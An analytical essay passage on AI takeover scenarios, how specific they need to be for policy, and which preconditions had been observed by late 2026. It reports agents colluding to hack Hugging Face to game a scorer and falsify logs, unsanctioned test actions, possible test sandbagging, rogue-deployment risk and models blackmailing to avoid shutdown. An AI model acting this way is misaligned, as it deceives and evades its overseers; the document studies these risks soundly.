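Each added detail makes a scenario less probable, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave several reasons on the *AI 2027* website for writing a detailed one. Writing out the whole sequence made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was. They compared the exercise to American military war games about a conflict over Taiwan. They also wanted readers to be able to look back in a few years and see who had been right, so they made concrete predictions and invited others to publish competing scenarios.

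Outsiders did check the work. In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal took apart one of the models behind the scenario's dates. One version of the model assumed that the length of the tasks AI can do keeps doubling, and that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, then all the doublings together, however many there are, take

4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

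AI 2027's curve for the length of tasks AI systems can complete reaches infinity in a little over three years, whether the systems start with tasks that last an hour or a second. Titotal worried that people were treating a rough model as rigorous research. It was a good criticism, and nobody could have made it if AI 2027 had only predicted "soon".

Detail also lets specialists from other fields contribute. Khlaaf, who used to work on safety engineering, could respond to the idea of AI seizing nuclear weapons by pointing out that nuclear weapons facilities are cut off from the public internet. Herbert Lin, who studies nuclear risk at Stanford, said that very few people in AI know anything about nuclear weapons. Many warnings give too little detail for an engineer or a biologist to contribute in this way.

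RAND's researchers studied three specific routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They couldn't rule extinction out, but found that all three routes required human action and that anyone attempting them would have to overcome major obstacles. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that they concluded AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of safeguards in the systems that control them. That could change if governments made AI part of the decision to launch, or if an AI gained access without permission. Studying a specific route therefore turned a general fear into two conditions that governments can watch for. Soares would answer that a superintelligence could take a route RAND didn't study, which RAND's work can't rule out.

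Detail also has disadvantages. A reader may find *AI 2027* convincing because of its detail, just as people judged Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A hostile reader may find one implausible event in it and dismiss the whole subject, although a takeover could happen without that event. The year in the title also misled some readers about the authors' views.

Scenarios also tend to be most detailed where readers need detail least, and can include hundreds of facts while leaving out the step that a sceptic doubts. *AI 2027* relies most on guesswork for the takeover itself. Brown made a similar criticism of Thomas Larsen's newer report, *AI 2040*. Even in its most hopeful scenario, with a global agreement on AI and the beginnings of space settlement, the machines take over at "some vague juncture".

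### Four degrees of detail

Asking whether a scenario is "specific enough" is too crude when scenarios can be specific in such different ways. The following scale is not an established one, but it separates four things that people might be asking for:

1. **A named outcome.** The writer says what might happen and gives no account of how. "It could kill us all by the end of the decade" is an example, even though it mentions a date.
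2. **Stated conditions.** The writer says what would have to be true. AI systems would need the ability to overpower people (capability), aims that gave them a reason to do it (motive), and a chance to act before anybody stopped them (opportunity). Carlsmith's premises are of this kind.
3. **A checkable path.** The writer describes steps that people could observe or test before the disaster, such as AI systems doing most AI research, or armed forces giving AI a role in launching nuclear weapons.
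4. **A dated narrative.** The writer tells one particular story, with actors and a timetable, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

Scenarios further down the list make more claims, so they are more likely to be wrong, but they also give critics more to test. No degree of specificity is best for every purpose, because a government needs stronger grounds to halt an industry than a person needs to spend an evening reading.

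#### Attention

A named outcome is enough to justify attention if the people naming it are in a position to know. Without that condition, we'd have to investigate every claim of catastrophe, since anyone can make one. The mathematician Timothy Gowers is a good example. Jacob Tsimerman, whose taxonomy of extinction scenarios came up earlier, won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel.

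Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he accepted even though he was less worried than Tsimerman. He didn't know how worried he should be, and he wanted more people to think about the subject because so much was at stake. He had relied on the objections that first come to mind, then discovered that these have standard replies, which have replies in turn. Giving the subject attention means considering at least those replies. It doesn't commit anyone to a conclusion, and Gowers says he is still far too uncertain to argue for one.

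#### Research funding

A funder needs stated conditions before paying for research, because research needs a subject. Requiring a checkable path first would often be a mistake, since part of the research is finding out whether such a path exists.

The search for dangerous asteroids is a precedent for acting on a risk without a specific scenario. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. Astronomers knew that large asteroids cross the Earth's orbit, that one had probably helped to kill the dinosaurs, and that an object a kilometre wide hits the planet every few hundred thousand years. They didn't know of any on course to hit the Earth, and nobody had written a dated account of the next impact. NASA reached its target a few years late. None of the asteroids it found is due to hit the Earth in the next century, so the search mostly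 reduced concern.

Astronomers could estimate roughly how often impacts happen from craters on the Earth and Moon, but AI researchers have no such record of takeovers, which makes it harder to say how much money to spend on the problem. Gowers repeats Tsimerman's argument that if mathematicians lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they could expect to save over eight million lives. The multiplication is correct, but nobody has shown that a mathematics institute could lower the risk that much. Modest funding can go ahead without such proof, and the first researchers' findings should influence how much funding follows.

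#### Regulation

To forbid something, regulators need a checkable path to takeover, because they have to say exactly what is forbidden. Stated conditions can be enough to justify rules that only require companies to test their systems or report accidents, since regulators use those rules to find out whether such a path exists. Forlini's complaint that Coxon gave regulators nothing to act on is fair if Coxon wanted a ban on some particular activity, but it is weaker as an objection to testing.

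Efforts to protect the ozone layer show how rules can become stricter as people confirm more steps in a predicted harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that gases called CFCs, used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom would destroy many ozone molecules, and more ultraviolet light would reach the ground. Other scientists could test each step separately.

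The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a huge seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to cut production by about half, while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole. By 1990 the evidence against CFCs was much stronger, and governments agreed to phase them out.

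Molina and Rowland had not predicted the hole over Antarctica. If they had written a dated narrative in 1974, they would have got the most dramatic event wrong, and manufacturers could have used the mistake to discredit the chemistry. Describing a causal path whose steps could be checked served them better. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because chlorine behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching it, and the industry found substitutes for CFCs fairly quickly. Still, a government could follow the same pattern by starting with narrow rules about steps that specialists already understand, such as a rule keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

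#### A halt to development

Better evidence would be a stronger reason to halt AI development, the most drastic measure, than a more detailed story would be. A dated narrative is a poor basis for a halt because its extra details make it less likely to come true, and no government should stop an industry because of what a fictional character decides in September 2027. A government would need to know that the capability was close, that nobody could rule out the motive, and that a halt would lower the risk enough to outweigh the lives AI could save in the meantime. Carlsmith's estimate is evidence about the size of the risk, but not about how much of it a halt would remove.

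Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this is too much to ask, since a misaligned AI might hide its aims until after the takeover. This serious objection applies far more to an AI's aims than to its capabilities. People can measure whether an AI system can run a research laboratory or break into well-defended computers, even if they can't tell what its aims are.

Governments could therefore agree in advance that companies must stop training more powerful systems once a model passes certain capability tests, unless they can show that it is safe. For this, a scenario needs a path that can be checked, but not other details such as the year. The agreement would also put the burden of proof on developers, as Karnofsky wants, but only for systems that had shown they could do serious harm. The weak point is the tests, because a model that recognised one might fail it on purpose.

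## Which steps of the scenarios have been observed?

Nobody has seen an AI takeover, but people can check whether the conditions for one are appearing. The scenarios described earlier rely on some or all of these five:

1. AI speeds up its own development.
2. AI systems act against their instructions.
3. Many AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) act together.
4. AI has the means to kill people on a huge scale.
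5. The economy can run without people.

The Sable story needs all five steps by its end. The slower scenarios need fewer, because an AI doesn't have to trick or attack people who hand over control gradually.

### How accurate has *AI 2027* been?

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its own numerical predictions for 2025 with events and concluded that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the transition from fully automated programming to superintelligence, which *AI 2027* placed within 2027, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing power to slow, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

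AI 2027 predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion, which was close to the roughly $20 billion that OpenAI reached. It was less accurate on a well-known programming test, where it predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 and the best model scored 74.5%. It also described one company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the gap between the top American companies was two months at most.

They averaged by category to get the 65%, so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, would not dominate. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%.

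In a July 2026 note, the forecasters raised their estimate to about 75%, and in August their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. For the August figure they dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, so the increase doesn't prove that AI sped up. They also acknowledged some misses. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects in mid-2026, and OpenBrain makes itself secure against criminal hackers. The forecasters saw no sign of the merger, and they noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet secure even against their own AI agents.

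*AI 2027* has been fairly accurate where it extends existing trends. It is too early to check its predictions about what goals a superintelligence would have and whether people would lose control of it.

### AI that speeds up its own development

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a less reassuring estimate two months later. It had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured progress with an index that combines many test scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before,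 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

The two findings are closer than they look. On METR's central figures, the pace rose by 0.9, to 1.9 times the old one, and AI accounts for 80% of that rise, or 0.72. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, not quite a doubling, but the margin of error easily includes a doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whose earlier work supplied Karnofsky's figures on computing power, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

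METR's estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, which may overstate the models' abilities. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. Employees said in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

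Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

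In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's internal data on ordinary work instead of test results. Between June and October 2026, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's models complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* had projected. This suggests that test scores are a poor guide to how soon AI could do a researcher's whole job. It doesn't directly contradict METR, since a model can improve quickly on tidy problems while people still struggle to use it for untidy ones.

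The *AI 2027* forecasters found METR more persuasive. They calculated that, if METR is right, AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of their scenario's schedule. The scenario expected a pace of 1.9 by the end of 2026, but that figure covers only better methods, while METR's 1.7 also reflects growth in computing power. If methods and computing power used to contribute half the progress each, and only methods have sped up, then methods must be improving 2.4 times as fast as before (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7), which is faster than the scenario expected.

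Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland's median date for an AI that can take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland now worries that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also reports that Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover within six to twelve months. The forecasters are well informed, but their forecasts rest heavily on the same report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond it.

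People still direct the research. By McCandlish's account, METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that design better machines, but so far METR has measured only a speedup in people's design work when AI helps them. METR found nothing that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

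Evidence from other companies is more limited. According to *2027*, a post on the blog therandomarchivist, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", but this is a remark rather than a measurement. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

### AI that acts against instructions

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises in a test environment and intended each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had made contact on an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in the attack, including some that recognised it was outside their task.

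The agents apparently did it to pass a test. Many had exercises that a fault had made impossible, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They also tampered with the records of their own work, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified passages, all small. Much of this effort was pointless, because the agents were trying to get around a check that OpenAI doesn't seem to have switched on.

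The attack is good evidence for part of the argument from instrumental goals. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and they sought information, allies and concealment because these helped them get it. A reader commenting on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* similarly suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete the task. But a system that breaks rules to pass one test may have no aim beyond it. The July attack doesn't show that any system has the kind of aim described in takeover scenarios, which AI systems pursue for months or years and hide from people who are looking for it.

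Other tests make it harder to dismiss the July attack as a freak result of one faulty test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. If each occurred in a different run, that is about 16% of runs. This rate can't be applied to everyday use, because testers choose situations in which a model has the opportunity to misbehave.

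METR has also studied how companies use their most capable models internally. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Keeping one going while people searched for it would be much harder.

### Agents that act together

Karnofsky assumed that AI systems would cooperate against people but didn't explain why. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had reason to cooperate because they were all trying to fool the same scorer. A general method for fooling it would help every agent that had an impossible exercise.

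The agents organised themselves surprisingly well. One handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with this one. Some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group. This weakens the objection that copies of an AI would act as rivals because each would care only about its own success.

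However, the cooperation lasted only a few days and the agents involved all had the same goal, so it is weak evidence of what agents from competing companies would do if their aims conflicted. The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers, and activity fell when many of their runs ended on 12 July. An AI that was taking over would have to keep operating after a loss like this.

METR's account has gaps too. Some messages were missing from its data, and its three investigators had so much to read that they used AI systems for much of the analysis, though they called those systems often unreliable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes "thousands" of collaborating agents, but METR's figure of about 1,200 is better supported. Axios has stronger support for its claim that companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

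The attack fits Rohin Shah's expectation, described earlier, that AI would fail in smaller ways before it could fail catastrophically. One investigator called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last, but it is unclear why there would be no more. People may still not learn enough from the smaller failures.

### Means of mass harm

An AI with hostile aims would still need a way to carry them out. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents can attack a real company, but killing billions of people would require much more than damaging computers. The scenarios with the most deaths usually involve an engineered disease.

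In the best experiment on this subject, researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little experience of biology to do laboratory work either with AI models from 2025 or with only the internet. The models brought no significant benefit, as about 5% of the people who had them completed the full set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the others. The result supports Eric Xing's view that laboratory work involves much more than information.

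But so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. By October 2026, nobody had published a similar trial of that year's models. The trial tested whether AI helps beginners, but an AI in a takeover scenario might hire, deceive or replace experts.

As a precaution, OpenAI now classes the biological abilities of its leading models as "High", and Anthropic has introduced stricter protections for its own, which the AI Futures Project counted as a prediction on track. These measures show that a company can't rule out its models giving an attacker serious help, but they aren't evidence that anyone has received such help.

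*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers used a drug-design system to find harmful molecules instead of medicines. The system produced thousands of molecules that might work as chemical weapons. Somebody would still have to make, test and deliver the weapons, and no AI system has yet done all of that. RAND's researchers found that every route to extinction they studied needed human action.

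### An economy that runs without people

Machines already do a lot of physical work, but people keep them running. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024. The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers, or more than 760 for every robot. The number of robots grew by about 9% that year. At that rate, it would take about 77 years for there to be as many robots as there are workers today. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would take less than ten years.

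These calculations are crude, since a robot can work all night but most can do only a few jobs. The Japanese company Fanuc has factories where robots build other robots for up to 30 days without supervision. People still design the products, bring in materials and deal with unusual faults. A machine civilisation would need its whole supply chain to run without people indefinitely.

Chip making shows how hard that would be. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people, even though machines carry the silicon wafers around modern chip factories and people seldom touch them. TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the equipment that prints the finest patterns. Each of those machines has more than 100,000 parts, made by a large network of suppliers. TSMC postponed production at its Arizona factory by a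 year, partly because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment.

Power supply is easier to automate on an ordinary day than after a disaster. A solar farm can run unattended for long periods, but crews have to replace broken equipment and repair the lines. After Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022, tens of thousands of workers restored power. An AI that had killed those workers would have needed robots that could do the same repairs, including climbing poles in flooded streets.

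This dependence is strong evidence against sudden extinction by an AI that plans ahead to keep itself running. It is weaker evidence against a takeover, because people could keep working for an AI that paid or threatened them. Better AI might also design better robots, so the protection may not last.

### Would permits, courts and building work slow an AI down?

Toby Walsh's objection that intelligence is not power is partly about delay, since even a brilliant system has to wait for permits, court rulings and building work. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

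new time = physical and legal time + thinking time ÷ speed-up.

Suppose a chip factory takes one year to design and three years to permit, build and equip. An AI that designed a hundred times faster would cut the total from four years to 3.01. No AI, however intelligent, could get it below three years unless it also found a faster way to build. In *AI 2027*, waiting for computer time limits research in the same way.

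The usual reply is that people can remove many of these delays. Early in the Second World War, American shipyards took about 240 days to build a Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel. The average later fell to about 42 days because the government wanted the ships urgently and the yards changed how they worked. In *AI 2027*, fear of China speeds up factory building in the same way. But urgency did not eliminate the physical work of building ships, which still required workers and steel.

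Some routes to power also require no permits. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without anyone's permission, and an AI could influence a president through good advice without building anything. The objection is therefore most convincing against a robot economy that covers the Earth within months, and less convincing against AI systems that first gain influence through computers, money and people and leave the construction for later.

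### Would people notice and intervene?

The AI researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues argued in 2023 that a takeover would require a fully automated economy, and that people would have many chances to stop on the way to one. Until then, they thought, a superintelligence would protect people because it needed them. They called humans "as fundamental to AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours". Swoboda and colleagues set out this kind of argument as follows:

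1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it, the loss of human control over its resources, a fully automated economy, its access to weapons, and the chance to switch it off.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. People can therefore prevent the threat.

They doubt that any checkpoint would work once a superintelligence existed, because it could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places. But an AI that used money and persuasion to get human workers would still depend on them, so the checkpoint would remain until robots could do their jobs. The main weakness of this checkpoint is that the workers might not know whom they were working for, or might not want to give up their wages.

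Swoboda and his co-authors have more hope for the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence. It can work only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, and companies and countries agree to stop. But new abilities sometimes surprise developers, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for that institute, but the companies' response is publicly documented.

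The events of 2026 partly support both sides. People noticed the attack on Hugging Face, and it did not lead to an AI takeover. But the agents' message board had been running since 8 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, the company found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, even though it owned both the agents and the computers they ran on. A more capable system that was trying to stay hidden might have gone undetected for longer.

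The checkpoints are real, but people can pass one while still arguing about whether they have reached it. Even experts who are looking for a checkpoint can find it hard to recognize. METR had access to much of Anthropic's internal data, yet its estimate of how much the company's progress had sped up ranged from a factor of 1.3 to 3. Agreement is difficult too. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. The Indian Express reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

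| Condition | Status in November 2026 | Best evidence | Still unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own development | Partly observed | METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled, mostly because of AI | That AI can do the research without people, or that the acceleration will continue |
| AI acts against instructions | Observed | The Hugging Face attack, and 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 UK test runs | That any system has a lasting, hidden aim of gaining power |
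| Agents act together | Observed | About 700 agents in one attack | That agents would cooperate for long, or across companies |
| Means of mass harm | Not observed | No significant benefit to 153 novices from 2025 models | Whether newer models help more, or could direct experts |
| An economy without people | Not observed | Robots, chip factories and power grids that still need human workers | How quickly better AI could replace those workers |

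## Does telling these stories do harm?

Predictions of an AI takeover can affect people whether or not they come true. Critics complain that these stories distract from the harm AI already does and help AI companies sell their products. Some researchers also worry that AI models trained on the stories learn from them how an AI behaves.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics who agree want more attention given to biased decisions, misinformation, surveillance and lost jobs. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee also thought apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did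 not rule out a catastrophe. A scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Bostrom and Tegmark tell wonderful stories, which makes their subject easy to talk about but doesn't make it the greatest risk.

Swoboda and colleagues, whose paper also examined the argument about checkpoints, set out the complaint as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
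   - hype about AI and investment in it increase
   - technology executives dominate the debate about policy, while arguing that companies should regulate themselves
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks
   - politicians concentrate their bills on future AI
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. It therefore distracts from the harm AI does today.

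For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the growing fear. They find little sign that politicians have neglected present problems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems, and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

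They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but accept that some trade-offs may exist. For example, removing bias from training data might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but do almost nothing to prevent extinction. Their evidence is mostly examples, and even the Californian one can also be read against them, because legislators spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed.

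In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how these stories affect readers. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out the best-looking results afterwards.

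One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower people's ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms, and in February those ratings rose by 0.18 points. People who had just read about extinction still thought present harms were more likely.

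In one conflicting result, from May, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses, this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, where the usual threshold is 0.05). In June the same rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The June p-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so this larger experiment did not reproduce the drop.

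The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they were not a random sample of either country. They also read a few headlines once, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. More seriously, the experiments measured only what readers thought, while the critics mostly complain about how governments and journalists use their time. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones. She was probably not trying to help the people who warn of extinction, since her post announcing the result, quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, called their subject "sci-fi doom".

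Some campaigners have the opposite complaint, that extinction warnings don't hold people's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that harm to jobs, relationships and mental health worried people more than extinction did. If they are right, extinction warnings never got enough attention to take much away from present harms. However, they wrote ten months before Coxon's resignation, and public attitudes may have changed since.

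### How many people fear a takeover?

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. In the Politico poll described earlier, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The summary in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says that about two-thirds "warn of moderate risk", but only 26% chose that answer. The rest of the 63% thought the risk was significant or the outcome almost certain.

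Neither question was specifically about a takeover, since people might also destroy humanity by using AI as a weapon. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. The 33% is the closest measure of fear of a takeover, but it isn't a very good one, because it includes people who are only slightly worried about either danger and leaves out anyone who is terrified of both but fears misuse a little more.

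The September warnings don't seem to have changed Americans' general opinion of AI. In March, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in late September 53% did, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Opinion had changed more over the previous year. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports that the March figure was 11 points higher than in April 2025. But the question was about daily life, so someone could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

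Over a longer period, fear of extinction has grown among American liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who are concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups could watch the same films and read the same warnings, so the stories alone can't easily explain why only liberals became more worried. Party politics may be part of the reason. The Blaze reported that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea because he wants America to lead the AI race.

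The polls can't show whether people changed their minds because of the news, a film or their own use of AI. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, and they show that headlines can make people slightly more fearful for at least a few minutes.

People who fear extinction continue to worry about work. In March, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up 14 points from a year earlier. During the September warnings, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* still reported concern that AI might take jobs. This is further evidence against the distraction argument, at least as a claim about the public.

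### Do AI companies gain from the fear?

Saying that a product could end the world makes it sound extremely powerful, which appeals to investors. Timnit Gebru, a critic of the AI industry, calls the extinction story a diversion created by the people who fund AI companies. Nature's editors argued that the story encourages countries to race each other, which brings the companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. David Thorstad, whose objection to counting future people came up earlier, adds that companies use it to look responsible while avoiding pressure over the harm they do now.

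One remark from inside the industry gives this suspicion some support. Anthropic tested whether AI models would blackmail fictional engineers to avoid being shut down, and some did. A member of the company's alignment team told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The team therefore chose its test partly for its effect on an audience. That is a reason not to treat the blackmail rate as a measure of everyday behaviour, but it doesn't mean the team invented the result. Models from other companies also resorted to blackmail.

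Many people who give these warnings have little to gain financially from them. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, and Coxon gave up shares by leaving Anthropic when he did. Academics and politicians signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside the chief executives. Swoboda and his co-authors also point out that executives in the tobacco and energy industries have usually played down the dangers of their products. In 2024 whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety, which a company that profited from fear would have little reason to do.

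AI companies can also have a commercial interest in reassuring people. Nick Clegg dismissed much of the speculation about future AI while he was a senior executive at Meta, which makes AI models. If the warnings are meant as marketing, they have not won the public's trust, though investors may react differently. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

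Even if every company exaggerated the danger for money, the danger could still be real. A locksmith who warns you about burglaries wants to sell you a lock, but that doesn't change the number of burglaries on your street. His motive matters only if you have to take his word for it, and you can calculate how much it matters with simple arithmetic.

Say you think there is a 5% chance that some danger is real. A person with nothing to gain would warn you 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. After hearing the warning, you should put the probability at

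(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%.

If you think a danger is 5% likely, and a salesman's motive would lead him to warn you 90% of the time whether or not it is real, his warning is worthless as evidence and your estimate should stay at 5%. Commercial interest is therefore a good reason to discount a chief executive's personal estimate of doom, but not the argument from instrumental goals, which anyone can examine without trusting the person who presents it.

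The same rule protects sceptics. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy rightly acknowledge that they can't in good faith say whether any sceptic has a hidden motive, but they also promise that their survey will "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics".

### Can the stories teach AI to misbehave?

Developers train a language model on a huge collection of text, including novels, film summaries and papers about AI safety, and then train it to act as an AI assistant. If most of the AIs in that text lie and seize power, the model may learn to predict that an AI assistant will do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

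In May 2026 Anthropic used this idea to explain why its model Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials. Euronews (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical account, says more cautiously that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. It also reports that a Claude model misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a different name, as if the model had dropped the character it acquired in safety training.

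They also trained models on new stories about AIs that behave well. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter public version, these stories, together with documents about the company's rules for Claude, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But the training could have worked even if stories about bad AIs hadn't caused the blackmail. To test that explanation directly, researchers would have to change how much a model reads about bad AIs in the first place.

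Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with four models that were small by current standards, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

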